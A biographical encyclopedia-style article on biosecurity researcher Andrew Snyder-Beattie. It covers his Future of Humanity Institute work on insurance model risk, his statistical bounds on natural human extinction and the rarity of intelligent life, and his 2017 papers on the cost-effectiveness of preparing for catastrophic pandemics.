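# Andrew Snyder-Beattie: from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme

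## Education and years at the Future of Humanity Institute

Andrew Snyder-Beattie is a biosecurity researcher and Managing Director of Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaking organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. He was previously director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group on humanity's long-term prospects.

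Snyder-Beattie argues that nature poses little risk of human extinction, that worst-case pandemics deserve their own field, and that defences against such pandemics are within reach. His first degrees were in mathematics and economics, and he came to study pandemics through insurance, ecology and the study of human extinction.

### Training

Snyder-Beattie holds a master's degree in biomathematics and a degree in economics. No reliable public source names the university that awarded the master's. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, a profile from his early years at FHI, lists astrobiology, ecology, finance, risk assessment and institutional economics among the fields in which he had done research.

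Before Oxford he worked in environmental risk assessment and at MetaMed, a medical research startup, according to *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, his page at the University of Oxford group where he took his doctorate. His current official biography, Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, describes the startup, without naming it, as a personalised-medicine company where he was a researcher. He is also an alumnus of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a Johns Hopkins programme for people early in their biosecurity careers, though his biographies don't give the year.

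From 2016 to 2019, when he was already director of research at FHI, Snyder-Beattie studied for a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in zoology. His supervisors were Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist who works on economics, and Michael Bonsall, a professor of mathematical biology. Bonsall builds models of how populations change and fits them to data from experiments and the field, according to St Peter's College's *Professor Michael Bonsall*. He also became Snyder-Beattie's co-author on extinction and the evolution of complex life.

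No reliable source gives the title of Snyder-Beattie's thesis, and the end date of the doctorate is slightly uncertain. The university's news item on one of the pair's papers, *Historical catastrophes may have accelerated major evolutionary changes*, still describes Snyder-Beattie as a DPhil student, though the paper's reference number dates from 2021. The paper most likely began as part of the doctorate and was published after it ended.

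### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the Oxford Martin School. He wanted to gather philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists and shield them from ordinary academic pressures while they worked on very large questions. Anders Sandberg, who has a background in computer science and neuroscience and worked with Snyder-Beattie on several projects, was there almost from the start. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI's method was to pick up a neglected topic, show that research could make progress on it, and move on once a field had formed.

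Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, was a central topic throughout. The term also covers outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

FHI was short of money in its early years. It had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and staff took on less relevant projects to bring in income. According to Sandberg, 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from private donors and 20% from the insurer Amlin. Open Philanthropy then became the largest funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was at the time the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff.

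A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it froze FHI's recruitment and fundraising. In late 2023 it announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", in a history he admits is not unbiased. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a secondary chronology, also links the closure to a 2023 controversy involving Bostrom. Snyder-Beattie had left well before these events to join the biosecurity programme of FHI's main funder.

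### From project manager to director of research

An earlier official biography, Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, puts his time at FHI at five years, first as a programme manager and later as director of research. No source gives the month he started or left. He was answering questions from the public as an FHI researcher on 12 May 2014, and a November 2015 report and a December 2017 conference agenda both list him as research director. If the five-year figure is roughly right, he arrived between the end of 2012 and the spring of 2014, and left between the end of 2017 and the spring of 2019.

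As a project manager he handled fundraising, recruitment and outreach. He raised over $3.5 million in research funding while at FHI, according to a biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre. The biography does not break the sum down by grant, but the total is too small to include Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million.

In Sandberg's history, Bostrom praises the administrators who kept FHI running, among them an "Andrew" who worked through his in-tray at weekends. Bostrom gives no surname, so he may mean someone other than Snyder-Beattie, and the remark is not reliable evidence about Snyder-Beattie's time there.

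### The Amlin project

Snyder-Beattie's main early responsibility was a research collaboration with Amlin, which FHI announced in May 2013. He oversaw a team of four, and Sandberg was the project's senior researcher.

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate what a hurricane or a flood might cost them. The insurer enters the addresses and insured values of the buildings it covers, and the software simulates many possible disasters to estimate the average yearly loss and the odds of much larger ones. A handful of vendors supply the whole market. If a widely used model is wrong, many insurers will underprice the same risk and take losses at the same time, even though each one acted sensibly given what it knew. This is a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from how the parts of a system interact rather than from a fault in any one part.

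Amlin had the financial crisis of 2007–2008 in mind. Banks and rating agencies had all valued mortgage securities with nearly the same models, and when defaults far exceeded the range of those models, "the whole market went at the same time", Amlin's head of underwriting modelling told the insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2015).

The collaboration's main public product was the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by 30 volunteers from universities, insurers, brokers, model vendors and regulators. Snyder-Beattie is one of six academics on the list of contributors. Its centrepiece is a scorecard with which a company can rate its own modelling habits. The company gives itself between 0 (good) and 5 (bad) on each of ten factors. Each factor has a weight, and the weights add up to 100. The total is

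S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀) / 5,

where *w* is the weight of a factor and *s* the company's rating on it, so that S runs from 0 to 100, the worst possible score.

The three factors with the highest weight, 14 each, are how evenly the company relies on different models, how evenly it spreads its business over different risks, and how much of its business is in markets where competition pushes prices far below the technical price (the price the risk would justify). Others cover the quality of the data, the number of available suppliers, and how often anyone checks a result that looks normal.

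For the two factors about spread, the working party used normalised entropy, a measure of evenness. If *n* models contribute shares x₁ to xₙ of the company's results, the entropy is −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ / ln n. It equals 1 when all the models contribute equally and 0 when one model contributes everything. In the white paper's fictional example, a company uses three models, one of which has five times the influence of each of the others. The shares are 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7, the entropy is 0.72, and the rating is 3. With a weight of 14, that adds 8.4 points to the total. The company scores 61.6 in the first year and 57.8 in the next. New suppliers have entered its market, which improves the score by 4.4 points, but its business has become concentrated in fewer kinds of risk, which worsens it by 2.8.

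The weights are the weak point because there were too few past cases of shared models failing to derive them from, as the working party would ideally have done. It instead combined rounds of structured expert judgement, FHI's computer simulations of an insurance market, and a pilot experiment on underwriters' biases. The weights are therefore a considered guess about what matters and have not been tested against actual market losses.

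The working party acknowledged this and described the scorecard as a way to make people think about their models. It advised against using the score to compare companies, and said using it for regulation "would definitely be unwise", since firms would learn to game it. That caution was partly lost at the launch on 4 November 2015. In its announcement, *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015), the Oxford Martin School presented the scorecard as a tool to help "firms and regulators" measure the risk.

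Sandberg later judged the project useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI, which passed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. The project still gave Snyder-Beattie practice at drawing reliable conclusions about disasters so rare that there is hardly any record of them, a problem that recurs in his later work.

### Extinction, diplomacy and biological weapons

His main project in these years was insurance, but he was already talking publicly about existential risk. In May 2014 he and Sandberg held a session on Reddit, and Sandberg published the highlights as *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain* (2014).

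In a public chat, a reader asked how likely it was that an animal influenza would start to spread between people and cause a pandemic. Snyder-Beattie thought the probability was low. He said that models he and his colleagues had been discussing suggested that a flu able to kill a third of the population would come about once in 10,000 years. A pathogen that kills its host quickly has little time to spread, he explained, so natural selection tends to trade deadliness against infectiousness. He found engineered pathogens especially worrying because this trade-off comes from evolution and no law of physics requires it. He did not identify the models, and a chat remark is weak evidence for such a figure. But his answer shows that by 2014 he was already distinguishing between natural and engineered pandemics, as he did later.

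When asked which existential risk the world was under-investing in, Snyder-Beattie replied, "All of them." He said that reducing such a risk is a public good between generations, and that people are bad at taking the welfare of future generations into account. He added that with biotechnology people also confuse risk with likelihood, since an extremely unlikely event can still be worth preventing if the stakes are high enough. He thought settling space could support many thousands of trillions of happy people, who in his view outweighed the billions now on Earth. That comparison will persuade only readers who give weight to people who may never exist, but the case for preventing a pandemic that could kill a large share of those now alive does not depend on it.

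In the same session, Sandberg noted that a typical mammal species lasts a few million years and estimated from this that the natural risk of extinction is on the order of one in a million per year. Snyder-Beattie later calculated a more careful limit on this risk with Bonsall and Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher who also wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a general-audience book on existential risk.

While director of research, he led a horizon-scanning project at the Leverhulme Centre, intended to map possible breakthroughs in AI and their social consequences. He also advised governments and foreign ministries on AI policy and wrote for the *Guardian*, *Ars Technica* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

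He also co-wrote *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a report meant for diplomats, and was listed last of its six authors. The report grew out of a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry, and the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, published it in January 2017. According to Timelines Wiki, its three recommendations were to create rules for geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), plan for global pandemic scenarios, and step up international work on existential risk as a whole.

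FHI did more work on biology after Piers Millett, a specialist in international policy on biological weapons, arrived in August 2016. He and Snyder-Beattie went on to write together about the case for preparing for extreme pandemics. Millett had spent more than a decade working for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and had been acting head of its support unit at the United Nations, according to the Wilson Center's *Piers Millett*. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $115,652 for his work at FHI. The grant was small compared with later funding, but it was specifically for biosecurity.

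In December 2017 Snyder-Beattie represented FHI in Geneva, where the institute held a two-hour side event on 6 December during the annual meeting of the convention's member states. The event's agenda, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), lists Millett as chair, with talks by Sandberg on how to predict which actors would be most dangerous and by Lalitha Sundaram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on emerging issues in biological engineering. Snyder-Beattie's talk, "Existential risk and cost-effective biosecurity", had the same title as a paper that he and Millett had published that year.

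## Research with Ord, Bonsall and Sandberg on extinction and the rarity of intelligent life

While at FHI and during his doctorate, Snyder-Beattie studied how often natural causes would drive a species like ours to extinction and how likely intelligent life was to evolve. For both questions, humans have only one case to study, the planet they evolved on and the species that survived, and much of the work consists of correcting for that.

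### An upper limit on natural extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall asked which extinction rates are compatible with the time humanity has already survived. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never died out. Adding up the known dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave out any that scientists have not yet discovered, but humanity's survival record covers all natural dangers, including unknown ones.

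They assumed that the risk is the same every year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. If μ is the yearly extinction rate and T is the total lifespan of the species, the probability of surviving at least t years is

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt).

We know t but not μ, so the authors used the formula to compare how well different values of μ predict the survival we observe. Statisticians call this measure of fit the likelihood of μ.

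Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so the main calculation uses t = 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of μ = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the probability of surviving that long is e^(−μt) = e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, survival would have been almost certain, and so about a million times more likely. The authors therefore concluded that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year.

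A less strict standard, which rejects every rate that would have given humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of lasting 200,000 years, lowers the upper limit to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 1 in 87,000. The limit also falls if the record of survival is longer. A fossil from Morocco with some more primitive features is about 315,000 years old, and the genus *Homo* emerged about 2 million years ago.

| Length of record | Limit at 1 in 10 likelihood | Limit at 1 in a million likelihood |
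|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figures for the genus depend on the extra assumption that our species faces the same risk as its whole lineage. That is open to doubt, since the genus split into several species and all but one died out. All the limits also depend on prior beliefs, so someone with very strong independent reasons to expect a high extinction rate could still expect one after seeing the record.

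Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to about 0.7%, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01%.

### The survivor problem

The obvious objection to this calculation is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only species that survive long enough can study their own record of survival. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, then every species that studies its own past will find that it has survived at least 200,000 years, however dangerous its world.

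Bostrom and Sandberg had worked on this problem at FHI. In a 2010 paper with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, they used the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes we could never find in our past because they would have prevented us from existing. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, works through their main example. Suppose each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. In each period, the chance that an eruption occurs and humanity survives it is then 5%, and the total chance that humanity survives is 55%. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about 1 in 11 past periods, although the true chance is 1 in 2.

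To test for such a bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second quantity, S, the time a species takes to produce observers. An observer here is anyone able to collect reliable data on the species' survival, for instance by dating fossils. They then calculated

L*(μ) = P(T > t | T > S, μ),

which is the probability of a record as long as ours among only those species that last long enough to have observers. The answer depends on how S behaves, and they tried four models.

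In the simplest model, observers arise in a single step that has the same chance of happening every year, such as a lucky mutation that makes language possible. If that step is likely to happen quickly, the original limits hardly change. If it is extremely unlikely, the likelihood approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt), and the limits move from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000. The shift is always less than a factor of two. When extinction is very likely, the few species that produce observers do so unusually fast, so those observers find only a short record behind them. For example, if species typically died out after 1,000 years and observers typically took a million years to arise, the exceptions would have a record of about 1,000 years.

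In the second model the chance of the step rises over time, for example as populations grow, and in the third there are several steps in sequence. Here the bias can be large, but only if observers are almost certain not to arise early. A species facing an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 per year would need around 16 separate steps to expect a survival record of about 200,000 years. The chance of observers arising within the first 10,000 years would then be less than one in a trillion.

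The fourth model fixes the wait at exactly τ years. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), which is 1 for every extinction rate μ if τ equals t. In that case, we could not infer anything about the extinction rate from humanity's 200,000-year record of survival.

The authors found this model implausible because almost every biological and cultural process involves some chance. They considered a world with an annual extinction rate of 10⁻⁴ and a fixed wait of 200,000 years, and put the odds of surviving that wait at 1 in 200 million. The correct figure is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million; the printed odds are close to those for 190,000 years. They argued that if we allow for luck on that scale, we should also allow that humans might have developed science unusually early, and that it would be overconfident to call this even less likely. The corrected figure makes their argument slightly stronger.

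They also pointed to archaeology. Modern human behaviour, such as making symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. The pace of development clearly varied, but this is only indirect evidence about how soon science could have appeared, because making art doesn't require the scientific knowledge needed to date fossils.

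Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that the authors did not need the correction at all. Their adjusted formula takes it as given that humans became observers, and asks only what the length of the record adds. But surviving long enough to become observers is itself evidence that the extinction rate is low. The full evidence is that humanity has lasted t years and produced observers within that time, and its likelihood is

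P(S ≤ t) × e^(−μt).

The first factor does not depend on μ, so it does not affect comparisons between rates, and the original limits return even in the fixed-wait model. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian would see 200,000 years of human survival and infer a low extinction rate, as should a human with the same information. In the supervolcano example, too, humanity's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, which cancels the bias in the number of eruptions that survivors see.

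Thomas acknowledges that the argument rests on a disputed view of how to treat facts about one's own existence. But the dispute makes little practical difference to the extinction limit unless one accepts something close to the fixed-wait model.

### Cross-checks and limits

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with evidence that does not depend on human survival. The highest estimate they found for mammals was 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000 for a single species. This is well below the limits of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000, though above the strictest limit of 1 in 870,000. Other hominins, the extinct relatives of modern humans, typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

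Mass extinctions happen at a much lower rate than any of the limits. Even counting 13 smaller ones besides the "big five", there have been 18 in 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years.

Supervolcanoes come closest to conflicting with the authors' limits on the extinction rate. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at one every 17,000 years. The authors wrote that this rate exceeds their limit of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly below it. It does exceed their limit of 1 in 87,000, which would be a problem if such eruptions usually wiped out humanity, but the evidence suggests that they don't. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years took place about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after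 it.

The limits cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, so they do not apply to nuclear weapons, man-made climate change or engineered pathogens, the last of which Snyder-Beattie was studying separately with Millett. Some natural dangers may also have grown, since air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors calculated that a natural disease could pose a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction only if modern conditions had made it between 14 and 870 times as dangerous.

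They concluded that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admitted that this part of the argument is far more speculative. They illustrated it with John F. Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their highest limit for natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, so the example shows only that a man-made risk could exceed the natural one even if nuclear war rarely caused extinction.

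Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that deep history provides little insight into the risk of a global catastrophe today, and that natural pandemics, asteroids and comets, and space weather could all pose large risks. This does not contradict the 2019 result, which concerns only extinction. Early humans did not depend on electricity grids or world trade, so their survival is poor evidence that modern civilisation would survive the same event.

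### The timing of evolutionary transitions

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021) applied similar methods to a much older record. Snyder-Beattie wrote it with Sandberg, Bonsall and K. Eric Drexler, an FHI researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology.

The paper builds on an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and in roughly another billion years the brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life. Carter saw no reason why evolution should need about as much time as a star provides, since the two are unrelated. If evolution usually needed much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it usually needs far more, so most planets never produce intelligent life, and on the few that do, it tends to arrive late.

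Carter explained the long wait with "hard steps", changes that are necessary for intelligence but would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the probability that all have happened by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets where they all happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, and the habitable time left afterwards averages L/(n + 1), where L is the planet's total habitable time. If L is 5 billion years and 1 billion remain, there were about four hard steps. Carter first suggested one or two, when scientists thought Earth had much longer left, and later revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

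Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed this calculation, starting with a fixed list of transitions and estimating how long each would take on average. The longest list had four: the origin of life, about 3.8 billion years ago; eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals), 1.8 billion years ago; sexual reproduction, 1.2 billion years ago; and intelligence, close to the present. In their model, each transition can happen only after the one before it, and then has a constant chance of happening per year.

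Observers can exist only where every transition happened in time. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors therefore divided the probability of the dates we see on Earth by the probability that all the transitions happen within the habitable period. As the average waits get longer, both probabilities shrink at the same rate. For equal waits, their ratio settles at n!/Lⁿ instead of falling to zero, where n is the number of transitions and L is the length of the habitable period. An average wait of a trillion years therefore fits the dates about as well as one of a quadrillion. Very short waits fit badly, because the transitions would have happened sooner.

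The authors also had to choose a prior, the probabilities they gave to different waiting times before looking at the dates. They gave every tenfold range the same probability, from roughly the doubling time of fast-growing bacteria up to 10¹⁰ billion years. The table shows the model's resulting probabilities for various chances of intelligent life evolving in time on a planet like Earth.

| Transitions included | Chance above 1%, before using the dates | Chance above 1%, after | Chance above 1 in 10¹², after | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴, after |
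|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% | 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

There are roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, so in the four-step model we are probably alone in it.

The most extreme numbers depend heavily on the prior. The dates are about equally consistent with a long wait and an enormously long one, so raising the maximum wait makes intelligent life look rarer. In the three-step model, the maximum would have to be as low as about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 in 10 chance of producing intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues consider such a low maximum unrealistic. They argue that a transition might require a very rare combination of events, much as a protein of 300 amino acids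 would have to fold into the right shape out of more than 10²⁸⁵. Proteins today fold within seconds because evolution has selected those that fold reliably, but no such selection existed before life began. This argument makes enormous waits conceivable but doesn't show how probable they are.

Uncertain dates also weaken the result. In a model with only life and eukaryotes, the probability that the chance exceeds 1% is 4% with fixed dates. It rises to 16% if life took between 0 and 900 million years to appear and eukaryotes took between 0.8 and 2.8 billion years.

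A second, independent origin of life or of eukaryotes would change the estimates much more, since it would rule out extremely long waits for that transition. Multicellular life, for example, arose more than 40 times, so its origin cannot be extremely unlikely.

### Objections to the 2021 paper

The correction for observer selection made little difference to the extinction limit, but the 2021 result depends on it. Without the correction, all the transitions would almost certainly happen within 100 billion years under the model.

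Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, would undermine their conclusion. It treats our existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Applying it multiplies by the probability that intelligent life evolves, which cancels their division by it. They reply that the principle would also support any bizarre theory that posits enough observers, and they leave the question open. Thomas's objection to the 2019 correction seems to apply here too, with much greater effect.

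*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a related objection to Carter by Whitmire. Before life began, Earth was no different from any other lifeless Earth-like planet. Whitmire argues that we should reason from that standpoint, and that the appearance of life here is then evidence that life starts easily.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) come closer to Snyder-Beattie's view, concluding that the early start of life on Earth does not rule out life being rare. They multiply the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability of being that person among all observers. The first rises with the number of observers and the second falls, which removes the preference for universes with many observers. Researchers still do not agree on how to reason from one's own existence,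 so the 2021 result holds only for those who accept its method.

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) presents a case that life starts quickly on planets like ours, but intelligence could still be rare if the later transitions are hard.

Biologists and Earth scientists object instead that the model ignores how Earth's environment changed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may be no hard steps, and that humans may have evolved late because Earth could not support them earlier. Humans need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Eukaryotes probably could not have evolved until oxygen first built up, more than 2 billion years ago.

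Mills and colleagues also question whether the transitions happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or the first to succeed may have taken all the available space and resources. Photosynthesis in plants and algae goes back to an ancient cell that took in a bacterium, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

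Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism in the 2021 paper. They tested a version in which the last two transitions had to wait for land animals and high oxygen levels, and still found a more than 60% probability that the chance of intelligent life was below 1 in 10¹². That figure relies on the same prior, however, and the test did not cover the possibility that earlier transitions also had to wait for the right conditions. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that the candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly, as Carter's model predicts, and that their own explanation works only if the rise of oxygen was likely, since an unlikely rise would itself be a hard step.

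Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, had meanwhile made Carter's model more flexible by adding catastrophes that can undo a transition. Steps that make life more resilient then have to follow a vulnerable step quickly, so hard steps can come in rapid clusters on planets where intelligence evolves. Such clusters could explain why so much complex life appeared in the last 500 million years, and earlier researchers may therefore have counted too few hard steps. The added flexibility also makes the model harder to test, because both even spacing and clusters can now fit it. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall list oxygen build-up among the limitations that future models should address.

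Astronomers may be able to test some of these ideas. Red dwarf stars last about a hundred times as long as the Sun, which gives hard steps far more time to happen. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, we would expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that those planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on older Earth-like planets. Finding them would be evidence against hard steps up to the evolution of photosynthesis, but it would leave open whether eukaryotes and intelligence are rare.

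## The case for preparing for the worst pandemics

During Snyder-Beattie's time at FHI, most of his colleagues focused on AI. Biosecurity had a large research community, but few people in it were thinking about catastrophes that could end civilisation. He told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that this gap drew him to the field. In 2017 he and Millett published two papers on such catastrophes in the journal *Health Security*.

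### Three estimates of extinction risk

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) begins with reasons to doubt that disease could wipe out humanity. A pathogen would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. But disease has driven some amphibians and a species of rat to extinction, and the Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who has it, and the 1918 flu reached virtually every human community. No existing disease combines such traits. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that evolution was unlikely to produce one that did, but that biotechnology might.

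They estimated the risk in three rough ways because there was no past human extinction to count. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. They warned that the survey's answers were probably subjective and unreliable.

For the second estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a risk assessment of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accident in a US laboratory causing a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the US, which gave a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead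 to extinction or a permanent collapse, which gave a yearly risk between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷. They called the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" but considered it conservative.

The third estimate relied on a pattern in the death tolls of wars and terrorist attacks, which roughly follow a power law. The probability that an attack kills at least *x* people is

P(X ≥ x) = x^(−α),

where α was about 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism. An attack that kills 100 times as many people is therefore ten times rarer. For 5 billion deaths the probability is (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5), or 0.000014. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that 5 billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave 5 × 10⁻⁷.

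This extrapolates far beyond any attack on record. The terrorism figure is also probably too high, because the formula assumes that every attack has at least one victim, while the rate of one attack per year comes from records that include hoaxes and threats.

### The cost of saving a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that it would cost about $250 billion to keep the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. They assumed that this would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anyone designing such a pathogen would try to defeat medical defences. The cost per life-year saved is

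C / (N × L × R),

where C is the money spent, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk removed. For extinction, they assumed a population of 10 billion that would otherwise last 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus*, and used a rounded figure of 10¹⁶ life-years. With the survey's 2%, the cost is

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125.

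| Threat | Expected events per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack killing 1–10 people | 100 | $25 million–$250 million |
| Attack killing 100–1,000 | 10 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Attack killing 10,000–100,000 | 1 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, laboratory research | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, power law | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–$50 |

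Preventing extinction looks this cheap mainly because the calculation counts everyone who might live in the next million years or so. The paper therefore repeats it with a discount rate of 5% a year, which makes the distant future count for almost nothing. The cost per year of life then rises to between $1,300 and $52,000 with the survey's figures, and to at least $190,000 with the other two methods. Rich countries typically consider up to $100,000 per year of healthy life a reasonable price for healthcare. With discounting, the programme meets that standard only if the extinction risk is above roughly 0.026% per century.

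Because the estimates were uncertain, Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended more research before anyone spent large sums. They also suggested cheap ways to learn what would work in an emergency, such as paying bounties to people who avoided catching flu for a year while keeping essential services running. They noted that the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, where Millett had worked, had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

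### Human agency

In the second paper, *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk comes from people, as Conn (2017) reported in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*. This is the risk of biological events severe enough to threaten civilisation or human survival. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called for a research community to bring together specialists in health security and in global catastrophes.

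People could cause a pandemic through a laboratory accident, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost-effectiveness paper explains why deliberate misuse is especially worrying. An attacker can look for combinations of traits that evolution would not favour, and choose them to defeat existing treatments. States have tried something similar. The Soviet weapons programme developed agents that resisted treatment and were harder to diagnose, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence of any state trying to build a weapon that could end humanity.

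Their case was weaker on terrorists' motives. They wrote that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, wanted biological weapons in order to cause human extinction. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, one of a series of critiques, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) says the research record shows this is false.

Snyder-Beattie also worked on preventing accidents. In a third 2017 paper, he, Sebastian Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed making laboratories pay for the risks their experiments impose on the public. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a laboratory would either buy liability insurance or include the price of the risk in its funding application.

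### Information hazards

Anyone who studies these dangers may discover something that would help an attacker. Such a discovery is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone to cause it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) examines three cases in which scientists had to decide what to publish. Lewis and Millett wrote it with colleagues including Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University.

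In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Defenders of publication replied that the paper had exposed the limits of relying on vaccines and prompted work on drugs.

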